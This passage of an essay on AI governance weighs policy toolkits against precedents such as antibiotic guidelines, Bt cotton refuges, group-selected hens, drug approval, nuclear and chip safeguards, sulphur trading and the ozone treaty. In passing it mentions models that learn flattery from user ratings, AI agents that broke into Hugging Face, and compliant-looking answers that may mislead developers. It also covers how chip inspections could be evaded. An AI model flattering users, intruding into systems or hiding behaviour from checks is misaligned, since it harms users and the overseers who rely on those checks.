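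He calls his solution pragmatic enforcement. Farmers who follow it share their beer and refuse selfish partners only when enough of the others are like them, and otherwise behave selfishly. They lose nothing when they are a minority, and in the two-type model the population consists entirely of them at least half the time.

Chassang also ran the economy with 100 farmers controlled by an OpenAI language model. The farmers' rules were short written principles, which were the same for every farmer at the start and all included some commitment to give beer to people. Each round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them, and the farmers revised their principles. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

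| Starting rules | Beer given to people | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who don't refuse others | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Enforcement helped, and the pragmatic version helped most, though a lead that large over the other enforcers would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Refusing partners also reduced production, and the two strictest groups made about a quarter less beer than the farmers who simply shared. No set of rules stopped the decline in how much beer farmers gave people. Under the first three sets, farmers who began by promising people half of their beer or more gave them about 6% by the last twenty rounds. The pragmatic farmers did better throughout, but they also gave less over time.

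Some of that decline may have nothing to do with competition. In each round, each farmer had a 25% chance of having one of its principles rewritten from scratch. If each of the ten principles a farmer could hold was equally likely to be chosen, the promise to share would have been rewritten at least once in about 92% of family lines over 100 rounds, even if selfishness brought no advantage. Similarly, as a company's staff and priorities change, its people may forget why it adopted a rule.

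Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors resemble pragmatic enforcement, since both apply a strict standard when others do and a looser one when they don't. Chassang's results give some support to that choice, because a principle that loosens under pressure can outlast one that ruins whoever follows it. But his farmers also refuse to trade with selfish partners, and that refusal gives them an advantage when they are numerous. Anthropic plans to promote its industry standards by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying. To copy the farmers, careful AI companies would have to deny careless ones something they need, such as cloud computing, customers or access to models. Chassang notes that the method needs agents who can see each other's rules and who depend on each other to produce anything. It would therefore not work on a company that does everything itself.

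### Evidence that would separate the toolkits

Changing incentives could be enough on its own if a company kept to a costly safety rule for years while rivals who were free of that rule overtook it. Anthropic's old pledge might have tested this, but the company withdrew it before the situation arose. An experiment could approximate the test at little cost. Fernández Domingos and Han gave both players in a race the same private risk. If they fined only one player for Unsafe choices, they could see whether that player still chose Safe after an unfined rival had pulled ahead. They could then replace each losing player with a newcomer who had seen the winner's record. If players still chose Safe after both changes, safe play would not need protection from selection.

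Controlling which systems spread could work without changing incentives if the people in charge of the tests kept them strict even when they stood to gain by relaxing them. The clearest example would be a country that kept its tests for a decade while its neighbours attracted developers with easier ones, without any treaty, trade penalty or subsidy to make up the loss. In Chassang's economy, the equivalent would be farmers who still gave people about half their beer after several hundred rounds, while the rewriting stayed on and nobody outside adjusted the rewards.

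A real law could also settle part of the question, if researchers recorded each company's conduct and market share before and after it took effect. They could then use the Price equation to calculate how much of any fall in careless business came from companies becoming more careful and how much from careless companies losing market share. The most informative cases would be careful companies competing with rivals the law didn't cover. If those companies kept their customers, incentives would have been enough, but if they lost customers and then dropped their tests, the law would also have needed to control the rivals' products.

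## Precedents for controlling what spreads: antibiotics, crops, medicines and nuclear material

Nobody has measured an AI law in the way just described, so the best evidence on controlling what spreads comes from other fields. Doctors have tried to limit the spread of resistant bacteria, and farmers have tried to limit the spread of resistant insects. A poultry scientist changed the rule for choosing which hens to breed. Governments have kept unproven medicines off the market and tried to prevent most countries from obtaining material for nuclear bombs. The cases differ in how large the effect was, how clear it is that the rule caused it, whether the target adapted, and why the people in charge kept enforcing the rule.

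### Antibiotics

Group A streptococcus causes most bacterial sore throats. Penicillin kills it, but during the 1980s Finnish doctors tripled their use of erythromycin, the oldest macrolide antibiotic. According to *Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep*, the share of these bacteria resistant to erythromycin rose from 5% in 1988 to 13% in 1990. In 1991 Finnish national guidelines advised doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides to outpatients with respiratory and skin infections.

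Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997) measured the result in *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*. Macrolide use fell 43%, from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992, and stayed near that level. Laboratories tested more than 39,000 samples of the bacterium between 1991 and 1996, and the resistant share fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996.

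The ratio of resistant bacteria to those the drug could kill fell from about one to five in 1992 to one to ten or eleven in 1996, a decline of about 17% a year. This was much slower than its rise of almost 70% a year between 1988 and 1990. At the 1992–1996 rate, reducing the resistant share from its 1996 level of 8.6% to 1% would take another twelve years.

A simple formula shows why the size of the cut matters. Let *u* be the daily doses per 1,000 people, *b* the growth advantage that each dose gives resistant bacteria, and *c* what resistance costs them when no drug is present. Resistant bacteria then gain on the others at the rate

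*ub* − *c*,

and lose ground only if *u* is below *c*/*b*. If Finnish use in 1988–1990 was already near 2.40, the two growth rates put the break-even point at about 1.65 doses. A cut to 2 doses would have slowed the rise without reversing it. This is a rough estimate from two points.

The guidelines covered the whole country, so Seppälä and colleagues had no region without them for comparison, and strains of this bacterium also become more or less common on their own. *Streptococcus pyogenes erythromycin resistance in Italy* reports that resistance in one Italian district rose from 6% to 50% between 1992 and 1996, then fell to 34% by mid-1998 as doctors prescribed fewer macrolides. That fits the Finnish result. But *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* reports that resistance among Italian children later fell although national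 use had stayed level, and that resistance in Slovenia rose while use was falling.

The clearest failure was in Britain, which restricted sulfonamides, an older group of antibiotics, in 1995 because they often caused rashes and doctors had an alternative (*Antibiotic Resistance*). Use fell by 97% between 1991 and 1999. Over the same years, the share of *E. coli*, a common cause of urinary infections, that was resistant to sulfonamides rose in London from 39.2% to 45.8%, according to *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)*. In Kronoberg, a Swedish county, doctors cut their use of trimethoprim, another antibiotic, by 85% for two years, and researchers detected no break in the resistance trend.

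The Kronoberg researchers also found no detectable disadvantage to the bacteria from being resistant (One Health Trust 2010). If this disadvantage, *c*, is zero, reducing use can slow the spread of resistance but cannot reverse it. Further mutations can lower *c* by repairing the damage that resistance does to bacteria. *Résistance au triméthoprime et aux sulfamides* concludes that susceptibility to trimethoprim and sulfonamides will therefore not return when doctors stop using them. Resistance can also persist because its genes sit on the same piece of DNA as genes for resisting other drugs that doctors still prescribe. *Drug resistance reversal* lists this among the possible explanations for the British failure, but also reports that when use of quinolones, another group of antibiotics, fell in 16 European countries, resistance fell in 15 of them.

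Finnish doctors changed their prescriptions after guidelines and an education campaign. They probably kept to the advice because it was easy to follow, since penicillin still worked and the specialists agreed. British doctors cut their use of sulfonamides far more sharply, so compliance does not explain why Finland succeeded and Britain failed.

The same question about *c* arises for AI. Suppose a developer stops training on users' ratings because they reward flattery. If flattery puts a model at no disadvantage, it can persist in every later version built from the same weights and data, and the developer will have to select against it. Unlike a doctor, though, a developer can withdraw a version from all its users at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

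### Cotton that kills insects

Bt cotton carries genes from a bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that make the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars, including the pink bollworm, which eats the seeds inside the cotton boll, where sprays hardly reach it. If every plant is poisonous, only resistant insects survive to breed. Some governments therefore require farmers to plant a refuge, an area of ordinary cotton where susceptible insects survive.

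The refuge works because a bollworm generally survives on Bt cotton only if it inherits a resistant copy of a gene from each parent. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of the gene is resistant, so that one insect in a million has two. If a million caterpillars hatch on land that is 95% Bt cotton, about one resistant insect survives on the Bt cotton and about 50,000 ordinary ones survive in the refuge. The resistant moth almost certainly mates with an ordinary one, and their offspring die on Bt cotton because they have only one resistant copy each.

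Resistance still spreads, but slowly. Let *q* be the resistant share of gene copies and *f* the refuge's share of the land. If moths mate at random and resistance costs them nothing, *q* rises in each generation by

*q*²(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*²).

*Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China* reports that the pink bollworm has three or four generations a year in the Yangtze valley. If one gene copy in 1,000 carried resistance at the start, resistance would take over as follows.

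| Refuge | Generations until half of all copies are resistant | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | About 15 | 4 to 5 |
| 5% of land | About 60 | 15 to 20 |
| 20% of land | About 260 | 65 to 87 |

In practice resistance does cost the insects something, so a large refuge may hold it back for longer than this, or indefinitely.

Arizona required a refuge of at least 5%, and 70% to 100% of Bt fields complied, depending on the region, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*. In *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the state's cotton every year from 1996 to 2005. The pink bollworm stayed susceptible to Bt cotton. From 2006 regulators let Arizona's farmers drop their refuges as part of a programme that released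 huge numbers of sterile moths, so that any resistant survivor would probably mate without producing young. In 2018 the US government declared the pest eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States.

India allowed Bt cotton in 2002 and required farmers to plant at least 20% ordinary cotton. Farmers widely ignored the rule. Researchers found resistant bollworms in the state of Gujarat in 2008 and in two neighbouring states by 2010. A newer cotton with two toxins went on sale in 2006, and resistance to it was widespread by 2015. In 2019, 94% of Indian cotton was still Bt cotton.

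A farmer who plants a refuge loses part of that crop to caterpillars, while the benefit arrives years later and is shared by all farms within the moths' flying range. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, a study of farms in the Indian district of Ballari, describes how Bt cotton displaced the crops that had served as natural refuges because it was profitable at first. In the second decade, farmers suffered massive losses to the pest that Bt cotton was supposed to stop.

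American regulators had more control. They made refuges a condition of the seed companies' permission to sell Bt cotton, and the companies required refuges in their contracts with growers. A few companies had to enforce the rule among their own customers, and they could lose permission to sell the seed if they failed.

China never required refuges. By 2007–2009 ordinary cotton had shrunk to 13% of the crop in the Yangtze valley. *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China* dates the first signs of resistance to 2008, two years after Bt cotton passed 80% of the area. Farmers then began buying second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, because it was cheaper and gave higher yields. About a quarter of the plants grown from this seed are ordinary cotton, so each of these fields contained its own refuge. By 2015 the bollworms had become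 susceptible again, without farmers needing to care about resistance.

Fabrick and colleagues found that similar genes cause resistance in all three countries, and concluded that management explains the different outcomes. But three countries are a small sample, and they differed in more than their refuges.

The biology transfers poorly to AI because agents do not mate, so an honest agent working beside a deceptive one does not make the other's copies more honest. The farmers' incentives are a closer match, since buyers of agents may also hope that others will pay for checking them. A rule requiring checks may work as badly as India's refuge rule unless somebody controls the supply. Developers that run their models on their own servers could do that, as the seed companies do for seed. China's experience suggests another approach, making the safer variant cheaper.

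### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. Breeders traditionally chose the birds with the best individual egg records. They often tested hens in single cages, which couldn't show which ones would kill their cage mates.

In *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare and productivity in livestock*, Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) set out the arithmetic. If *D* is the effect of a hen's genes on her own output, *S* their effect on each cage mate and *n* the number of birds in the cage, her total effect is

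*D* + (*n* − 1)*S*.

A bully in a cage of nine hens might lay 20 extra eggs but cause each of her eight companions to lay five fewer, lowering the cage's output by 20 eggs. Breeders will choose her if they rank individual hens but not if they rank cages.

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began ranking cages of hens in 1982. He housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected the family as a whole. Muir (1996) reports in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* that yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and the laying rate rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days a hen was alive. Longer survival roughly doubled output, and faster laying added about 30%.

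Muir kept his unselected comparison birds in single cages, so these figures cannot rule out that conditions in the shared cages also improved over the years. A later trial, described in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014), removes most of that doubt. Researchers put birds with untrimmed beaks from three lines into cages of twelve. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the birds selected by cage had died, against 54% of an unselected line. A commercial line from the same stock, which breeders had kept selecting in single cages for about twenty years, lost 89%, though it was the most productive of the three in single cages.

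The method depends on housing relatives together. If nine unrelated hens share a cage, the cage's result is a poor guide to any one hen's genes. In Ellen and colleagues' formula, the accuracy of selection grows with [(*n* − 1)*r* + 1]/*n*, where *n* is the number of hens in the cage and *r* is their relatedness. If the variation between cages stays the same, the comparison is 3/9 for nine half-sisters (*r* = 1/4) against 1/9 for nine unrelated hens.

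Commercial results have been weaker. Ellen and colleagues describe six generations of selection at a breeding company, which kept candidates for breeding in single cages and judged them by how long their caged relatives lived. Hens bred for survival outlived unselected birds by 13 days in one generation and 19 in another, but died 12 days sooner in a third. The company had to mate its birds before it knew how long most of their relatives would live. Egg producers also buy hens crossbred from different lines, and when breeders crossed Muir's gentle hens with a commercial line, the offspring died at rates closer to those of the commercial line.

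A breeder owns the birds and decides which ones reproduce, so enforcement is simple, and Muir's hens laid more eggs. Producers had less reason to want peaceful hens while they could limit pecking by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. The European Union banned conventional battery cages from 2012, and Ellen and colleagues expect it to ban beak trimming too, which would make peaceful hens more valuable. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that breeding companies now test families in several kinds of group housing. If the bans lead more breeders to select birds this way, regulating decision-makers will have helped change a fitness criterion.

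Selecting on visible behaviour can mislead even when the animals, like these hens, have not learned to evade the test. Muir and colleagues point out that a hen that stops dust-bathing may still want to do it, and that dust-bathing helps control parasites. They also cite a comparison in which the heartbeat of a flighty strain of hens returned to normal sooner after a fright than that of a docile strain, perhaps because the docile birds were too frightened to move. A developer who selects models for calm and compliant answers could be misled in the same way.

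Hen breeding closely matches the breeder scenario for AI. Developers run many of their tests on one model at a time, which is like testing hens in single cages, but customers increasingly run agents together. Scoring agents in groups would count the harm that one agent does to the others' work. Copies of one model are ideal for such groups because they share all their weights.

But a cage's egg count includes only what happens inside the cage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated very well. A group score for AI would therefore have to subtract harm to outsiders, or it would favour agents that work well together while harming everyone else.

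### Medicines before sale

Before 1962 an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ruled within 180 days that the company had not shown the drug was safe. In 1962 Congress removed the time limit, required proof that a drug does what its maker claims, and gave the FDA power over trials in patients. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think the new rules alone would not have stopped thalidomide.

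In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how much the law had reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to the years before it, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The equation predicted about 41 new compounds a year for the later period, so he attributed the entire fall to the law. The United States had also gone from introducing 13% more new compounds than Britain to about half as many.

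The fall in new drugs would have done little harm if the FDA had blocked mainly useless ones. Peltzman checked this against the American Medical Association's evaluations. Reading them deliberately harshly, he classed 16 of 80 compounds from 1960–62 as doubtful, and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. If the earlier share, 20%, also held in the 1950s, the United States lost about seven doubtful compounds a year and about nineteen sound ones. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He also found that the 16 doubtful drugs lost about 13% of their market share each year, so buyers were already abandoning them, though slowly.

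The estimate is open to several criticisms. The number of new compounds had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that drop, but he fitted it to only fifteen years of data. He also used what people paid for a drug to estimate its value, which is doubtful if neither patients nor doctors could tell whether it worked. He left the law's effects on safety to a separate study.

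Peltzman's sample may matter most, because it omits combinations and duplicates of existing drugs. Companies launched 298 of these a year before the law and 94 a year after it. He acknowledged that the medical association was especially critical of combinations. The FDA later reviewed products it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. The law may therefore have prevented much more waste than Peltzman measured.

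*Peltzman Revisited* re-examined the question with recent data and found that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The manufacturers still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before approval, so the episode is stronger evidence against slow approval than against requiring proof that a product works.

Drug regulation changed how companies behaved, even though the compounds themselves could not adapt to it. An older Cato Institute article reports that by 1976 developing a drug cost about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Smaller American firms in particular gave up discovering drugs, so regulating products also changed which companies survived.

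The FDA has applied the rule for more than sixty years. Its officials have a reason to stay strict, because the victims of a harmful drug they approved are easier to identify than the patients who died waiting for a good one. Established drug companies also benefit from the rule, because approval persuades doctors that a drug works. Since 1992 these companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, which gives the agency a steady income but also makes it depend on the firms it judges.

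Approval before sale is the closest existing model for a strict deployment filter on AI. But a drug stays the same molecule after approval, while a developer may update a model every few weeks and its users can attach new tools and prompts. Most of a drug's dangers fall on the people who take it, so Peltzman could use buyers' choices as evidence of a drug's value. His method would not count the harm an AI agent can do to people who never chose to use it, so a filter on AI might be worthwhile even if it held back several good systems for every bad one.

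### Bomb material and chips

Proposals to control AI chips often take nuclear safeguards as their model. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

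Inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one weapon. At each plant they compare the books with their own measurements and calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock.

The result should be close to zero. But at a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten weapons. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

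In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspections don't fully explain why so few do, since many countries were protected by a nuclear ally and others never wanted a bomb. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for states choosing whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

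Some countries found ways around nuclear controls. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters then agreed on common rules. Iraq enriched uranium in secret while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

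Detecting a problem also doesn't solve it. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The inspectors could report the stockpile but had no power to remove it.

Nuclear controls have lasted partly because the states that already have bombs want to keep others from getting them, and because countries without bombs gain some assurance that their neighbours aren't building them. Chip controls have a narrower base of support because chipmakers lose sales under them.

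| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity that matters** | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 2,900 Nvidia H100s for 100 days to reach the EU's threshold, and fewer as chips improve |
| **Ordinary uses** | Few, such as research reactors and ships' engines | Almost any business that uses AI |
| **Traces** | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can collect on a swab | None that are distinctive, though large sites use conspicuous amounts of power |
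| **Producers** | More than a dozen countries can enrich uranium | One Taiwanese company makes most of the leading chips, on machines that only one Dutch company supplies |
| **Result** | A weapon that can explode once | A model that people can copy without limit |

Chips have the advantage in two respects. Fewer producers make them, and inspectors can count them one by one, whereas plutonium flows through pipes and sticks to them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could sample some chips and check the records against what the developer declared. Suppose a company secretly uses 2,900 of its 100,000 chips for a banned project. Inspectors who pick 100 chips at random have a

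1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one of them. This works only for chips that the inspectors know about. The median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 would be enough for 48 such projects.

The amount of computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance also falls much faster than the amount of material needed for a bomb, which depends largely on physics. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this computing requirement was halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a project that now takes 2,900 chips for 100 days would take about 45 chips for the same time. A limit that covers a handful of companies today would then have to cover thousands of buyers, or it would miss most of the projects capable of the same result.

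The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model has been trained. If a thief takes 25 kg of uranium-235, an inspector can discover the loss by weighing the remaining stock. But someone can copy a model's weights while leaving the original in place, then send the copy abroad without a physical shipment that anyone could stop.

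## Precedents for changing incentives: pollution, the ozone layer and accident liability

Governments have often let the same people continue a dangerous activity but changed their financial incentives. American power companies had to hold a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Countries that stayed out of the treaty protecting the ozone layer lost trade with those that joined. Employers whose workers are often injured pay more for insurance. Companies that supplied plastics for medical implants faced lawsuits when the implants failed. The first three policies probably reduced the harm they addressed. The lawsuits drove suppliers out of the market, although the main defendant won every case that went to trial.

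### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 the US Congress required power plants to hold one permit, called an allowance, for every ton of the gas they emitted. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), the law covered the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 from 2000, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the continental United States. From 2000 it also capped their total emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave companies their allowances free, and companies could sell any they didn't need or save them for later years.

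Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons a year and receive 50 allowances each. One can clean up for $100 a ton and the other for $500. If each must halve its own emissions, together they spend $30,000. If they can trade, the first plant removes all 100 of its tons for $10,000 and sells its 50 allowances to the second, which cuts nothing. At a price of $300 an allowance, each plant is $10,000 better off than without trading, and total emissions are still 100 tons. Even a free allowance discourages pollution, because a plant that uses it gives up the money it could have made by selling it.

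Between 1990 and 2004 power plants' emissions fell by 36%, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, although coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Railway deregulation caused part of the fall. Laws of 1976 and 1980 had let American railways set their own rates, and the cost of hauling low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants switched to this coal because it had become cheaper than high-sulphur coal, and emissions were already falling before the allowance system began. Schmalensee and Stavins report an estimate that the railways account for about a third of the early reductions and the allowances for two-thirds.

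Most of the early reduction came from plants that stayed open and changed how they worked. Units that mainly switched to cleaner coal or blended it in accounted for 59% of the reduction. Units that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, accounted for 28%, and units that closed accounted for 2%. The figures may not fully capture movement of generation from dirtier plants to cleaner ones, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

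Compliance cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, well below the forecasts. Trading explains only part of the difference. Chan, Chupp and colleagues, in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, compared the actual system with a uniform limit on each plant's emission rate that would have produced the same total emissions in 2002, and found that trading saved $200 million that year.

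Trading also moved pollution to the East, where more people breathe the air. An allowance covers one ton wherever a plant emits it, and plants west of the Mississippi sold allowances to eastern plants. In the working-paper version, Chan and colleagues estimate that health damage in 2002 was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had used only its own allowances.

Legislators wanted the policy to protect lakes and forests, which have recovered much more slowly than they expected. But sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage people's health, and recent estimates put the policy's total benefit at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95% of it from better health. The charge on sulphur dioxide thus had a helpful side effect that legislators had barely considered, unlike the charge on one trait in the token market, which destroyed another trait that buyers wanted.

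In the 1970s the government had limited pollution in the air near the ground, and power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys in response, many over 500 feet high. The air near the plants improved, but the sulphur fell as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. The 1990 law instead used continuous monitors to count the tons leaving each chimney, so a company gained nothing by building a taller one. The fine was $2,000 for each ton without an allowance, and almost every plant complied. An allowance sold for $273 in the 2004 auction, so the fine would have deterred cheating even if the monitors had caught only one excess ton in seven.

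Companies supported the system partly because the government had given them valuable allowances, and both parties in Congress voted for it by large majorities. But the law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency lower the cap when evidence about health improved. In 2005 the agency tried to do so through a separate rule, and the price of an allowance passed $1,200. Several states and power companies sued, and the day a federal court struck the rule down in July 2008, the price fell from $315 to $115. The government later replaced nationwide trading with limits for each state, and by the 2012 auction an allowance cost 56 cents. Pollution did not return when the market ended, as emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010. But companies that had cut emissions early to save allowances were left with allowances worth almost nothing. An AI developer that invests in safety because it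 expects strict liability would take a similar political risk.

A chimney monitor measures sulphur emissions directly, but no instrument measures AI risk. A government could cap and trade computing power because it can be counted, but computing power is more like the coal a plant burns than the sulphur it emits. A cap on coal would have given plants no reason to switch to lower-sulphur coal, and that switch produced most of the early reduction in emissions. Similarly, a cap on computing power would reward developers for training less but not for training more safely.

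### The ozone treaty

In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A country that kept using them would still benefit if everyone else stopped, so each country had a reason to leave the effort to others.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made it expensive for countries not to join. Dugoua (2021) describes its timetable for cutting CFCs, its restrictions on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and its threat to ban trade in products made with them. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* explains that developing countries hesitated to ratify a treaty they might be unable to afford, so members added a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to change their equipment. Developing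 countries also had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, while rich countries had to stop by 1996.

Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 30, and that it would lose 50 if the whole world refused to trade these goods with it. If members account for a share *n* of that trade, and the fund would pay the country *f*, joining is worthwhile when

50*n* + *f* > 30.

Without the fund, countries join only once members account for more than 60% of the trade. If the fund pays 15, the threshold falls to 30%. Each new member raises *n* and gives the next country more reason to join. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models treaties as such games, in which one government's membership can speed up or delay another's. It uses ratification dates to estimate this effect for the Montreal Protocol. Chassang's farmers, who refused to trade with selfish partners, faced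 a similar threshold.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Rabe (2026) calls the treaty and its amendments the "gold standard" of global environmental governance, and within a decade the production and use of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%. It is less certain how much of this decline the treaty caused. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty. Because every country joined, researchers also have no lasting group of outsiders for comparison, and Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022), in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, note how few rigorous causal studies exist. The best indirect evidence comes from patents on CFC substitutes, which rose by about 135% after the agreement, on a cautious estimate that uses other chemicals as the comparison.

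The Montreal Protocol's cuts were measured from each country's past output of chlorofluorocarbons, so producers and governments could secure a higher starting allowance by raising output before the treaty existed. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) reports signs that this incentive raised world production in the run-up to the negotiations. An AI agreement that based limits on each company's current computing use would invite the same response.

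Some members later broke the rules. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision XXII/16* records that the Republic of Korea exported 55 tonnes of a restricted CFC substitute over two years to a country that had not ratified a later amendment. Korea then took measures to stop such exports. Researchers sampling the atmosphere also traced new emissions of CFC-11 to China, years after production of the chemical should have ended.

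Abman and colleagues found that new trade agreements led countries to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their targets, though they mostly stayed within them. Clauses on those chemicals in the trade agreements offset the increase, even when the agreements had no way to enforce them.

Punishment played a small part in compliance. The treaty's procedure starts with help with data, technology and money, then moves to cautions, and allows suspension only in extreme cases. By 2022 the members had suspended nobody. Governments had other reasons to stay, including trade, the fund and the interests of their own chemical companies, which could sell the replacements. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* argues that the treaty was a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. Members delayed phasing out methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers relied on,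 because replacing it was less profitable.

Hydrofluorocarbons, used as replacements, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The original timetables were based only on damage to ozone, and members did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

A few countries and companies control the supply of advanced chips, so members of an AI treaty could give other countries a reason to join by selling chips only to one another. Violations would be harder to detect than under the 1987 Montreal Protocol because a secret training run, unlike CFC emissions, can't be detected in the atmosphere. If the United States and China account for most of frontier AI, neither can rely on a large group of other members, as countries could in 1987, to make staying out costly for the other. Developers also don't yet have a safer substitute that would earn them as much as the most capable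 models, so AI may resemble methyl bromide more than CFCs.

### Premiums that follow a firm's accident record

Before the 1910s, an American worker injured on the job usually had to sue and show that the employer had been negligent. Many victims and their families received nothing, and those who were compensated received about a year's income on average, according to the economic historian Price Fishback. Between 1911 and 1920, most states replaced this system with workers' compensation, under which employers pay set benefits for injuries at work regardless of fault, and workers largely give up the right to sue.

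Most employers buy insurance against these payments. Insurers base a large company's premium mainly on its own accident record, a method called experience rating. A small company pays something closer to the average for its industry, because its record is a poor guide to its risk. Suppose a careful firm with 20 workers has a 4% chance of a serious accident each year, and a careless one has an 8% chance. After three years, 88% of the careful firms and 78% of the careless ones will have had no accident, so an insurer can hardly tell them apart. With 2,000 workers and the same risk per person, the careful firm would have about 12 accidents over the same period and the careless one about 24.

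Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used 1982 data on workers and occupational deaths to estimate how workers' compensation affects fatal accidents. They concluded that without it, the rate of fatal accidents would be more than 20% higher. Every state had compensation by then, so this estimate extrapolates from differences in benefits to a situation with no compensation at all. States with generous benefits may also have been safer for other reasons.

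Higher benefits give employers more reason to prevent injuries, but they may also lead workers to take less care or file more claims. John Ruser's *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* shows in a model that higher benefits raise injury rates less in companies whose premiums follow their own records more closely. Fishback's research on the early twentieth century found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose after states adopted compensation. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where managers could seldom watch them. An employer's incentive does little where the employer cannot control workers' conduct, and an AI developer has the same difficulty once customers run its model on their own computers.

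The Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* puts the American rate of fatal work injuries at six times Britain's and argues that differences in industry cannot explain the gap. A country can have premiums and still be dangerous to work in, though this comparison does not show that premiums fail.

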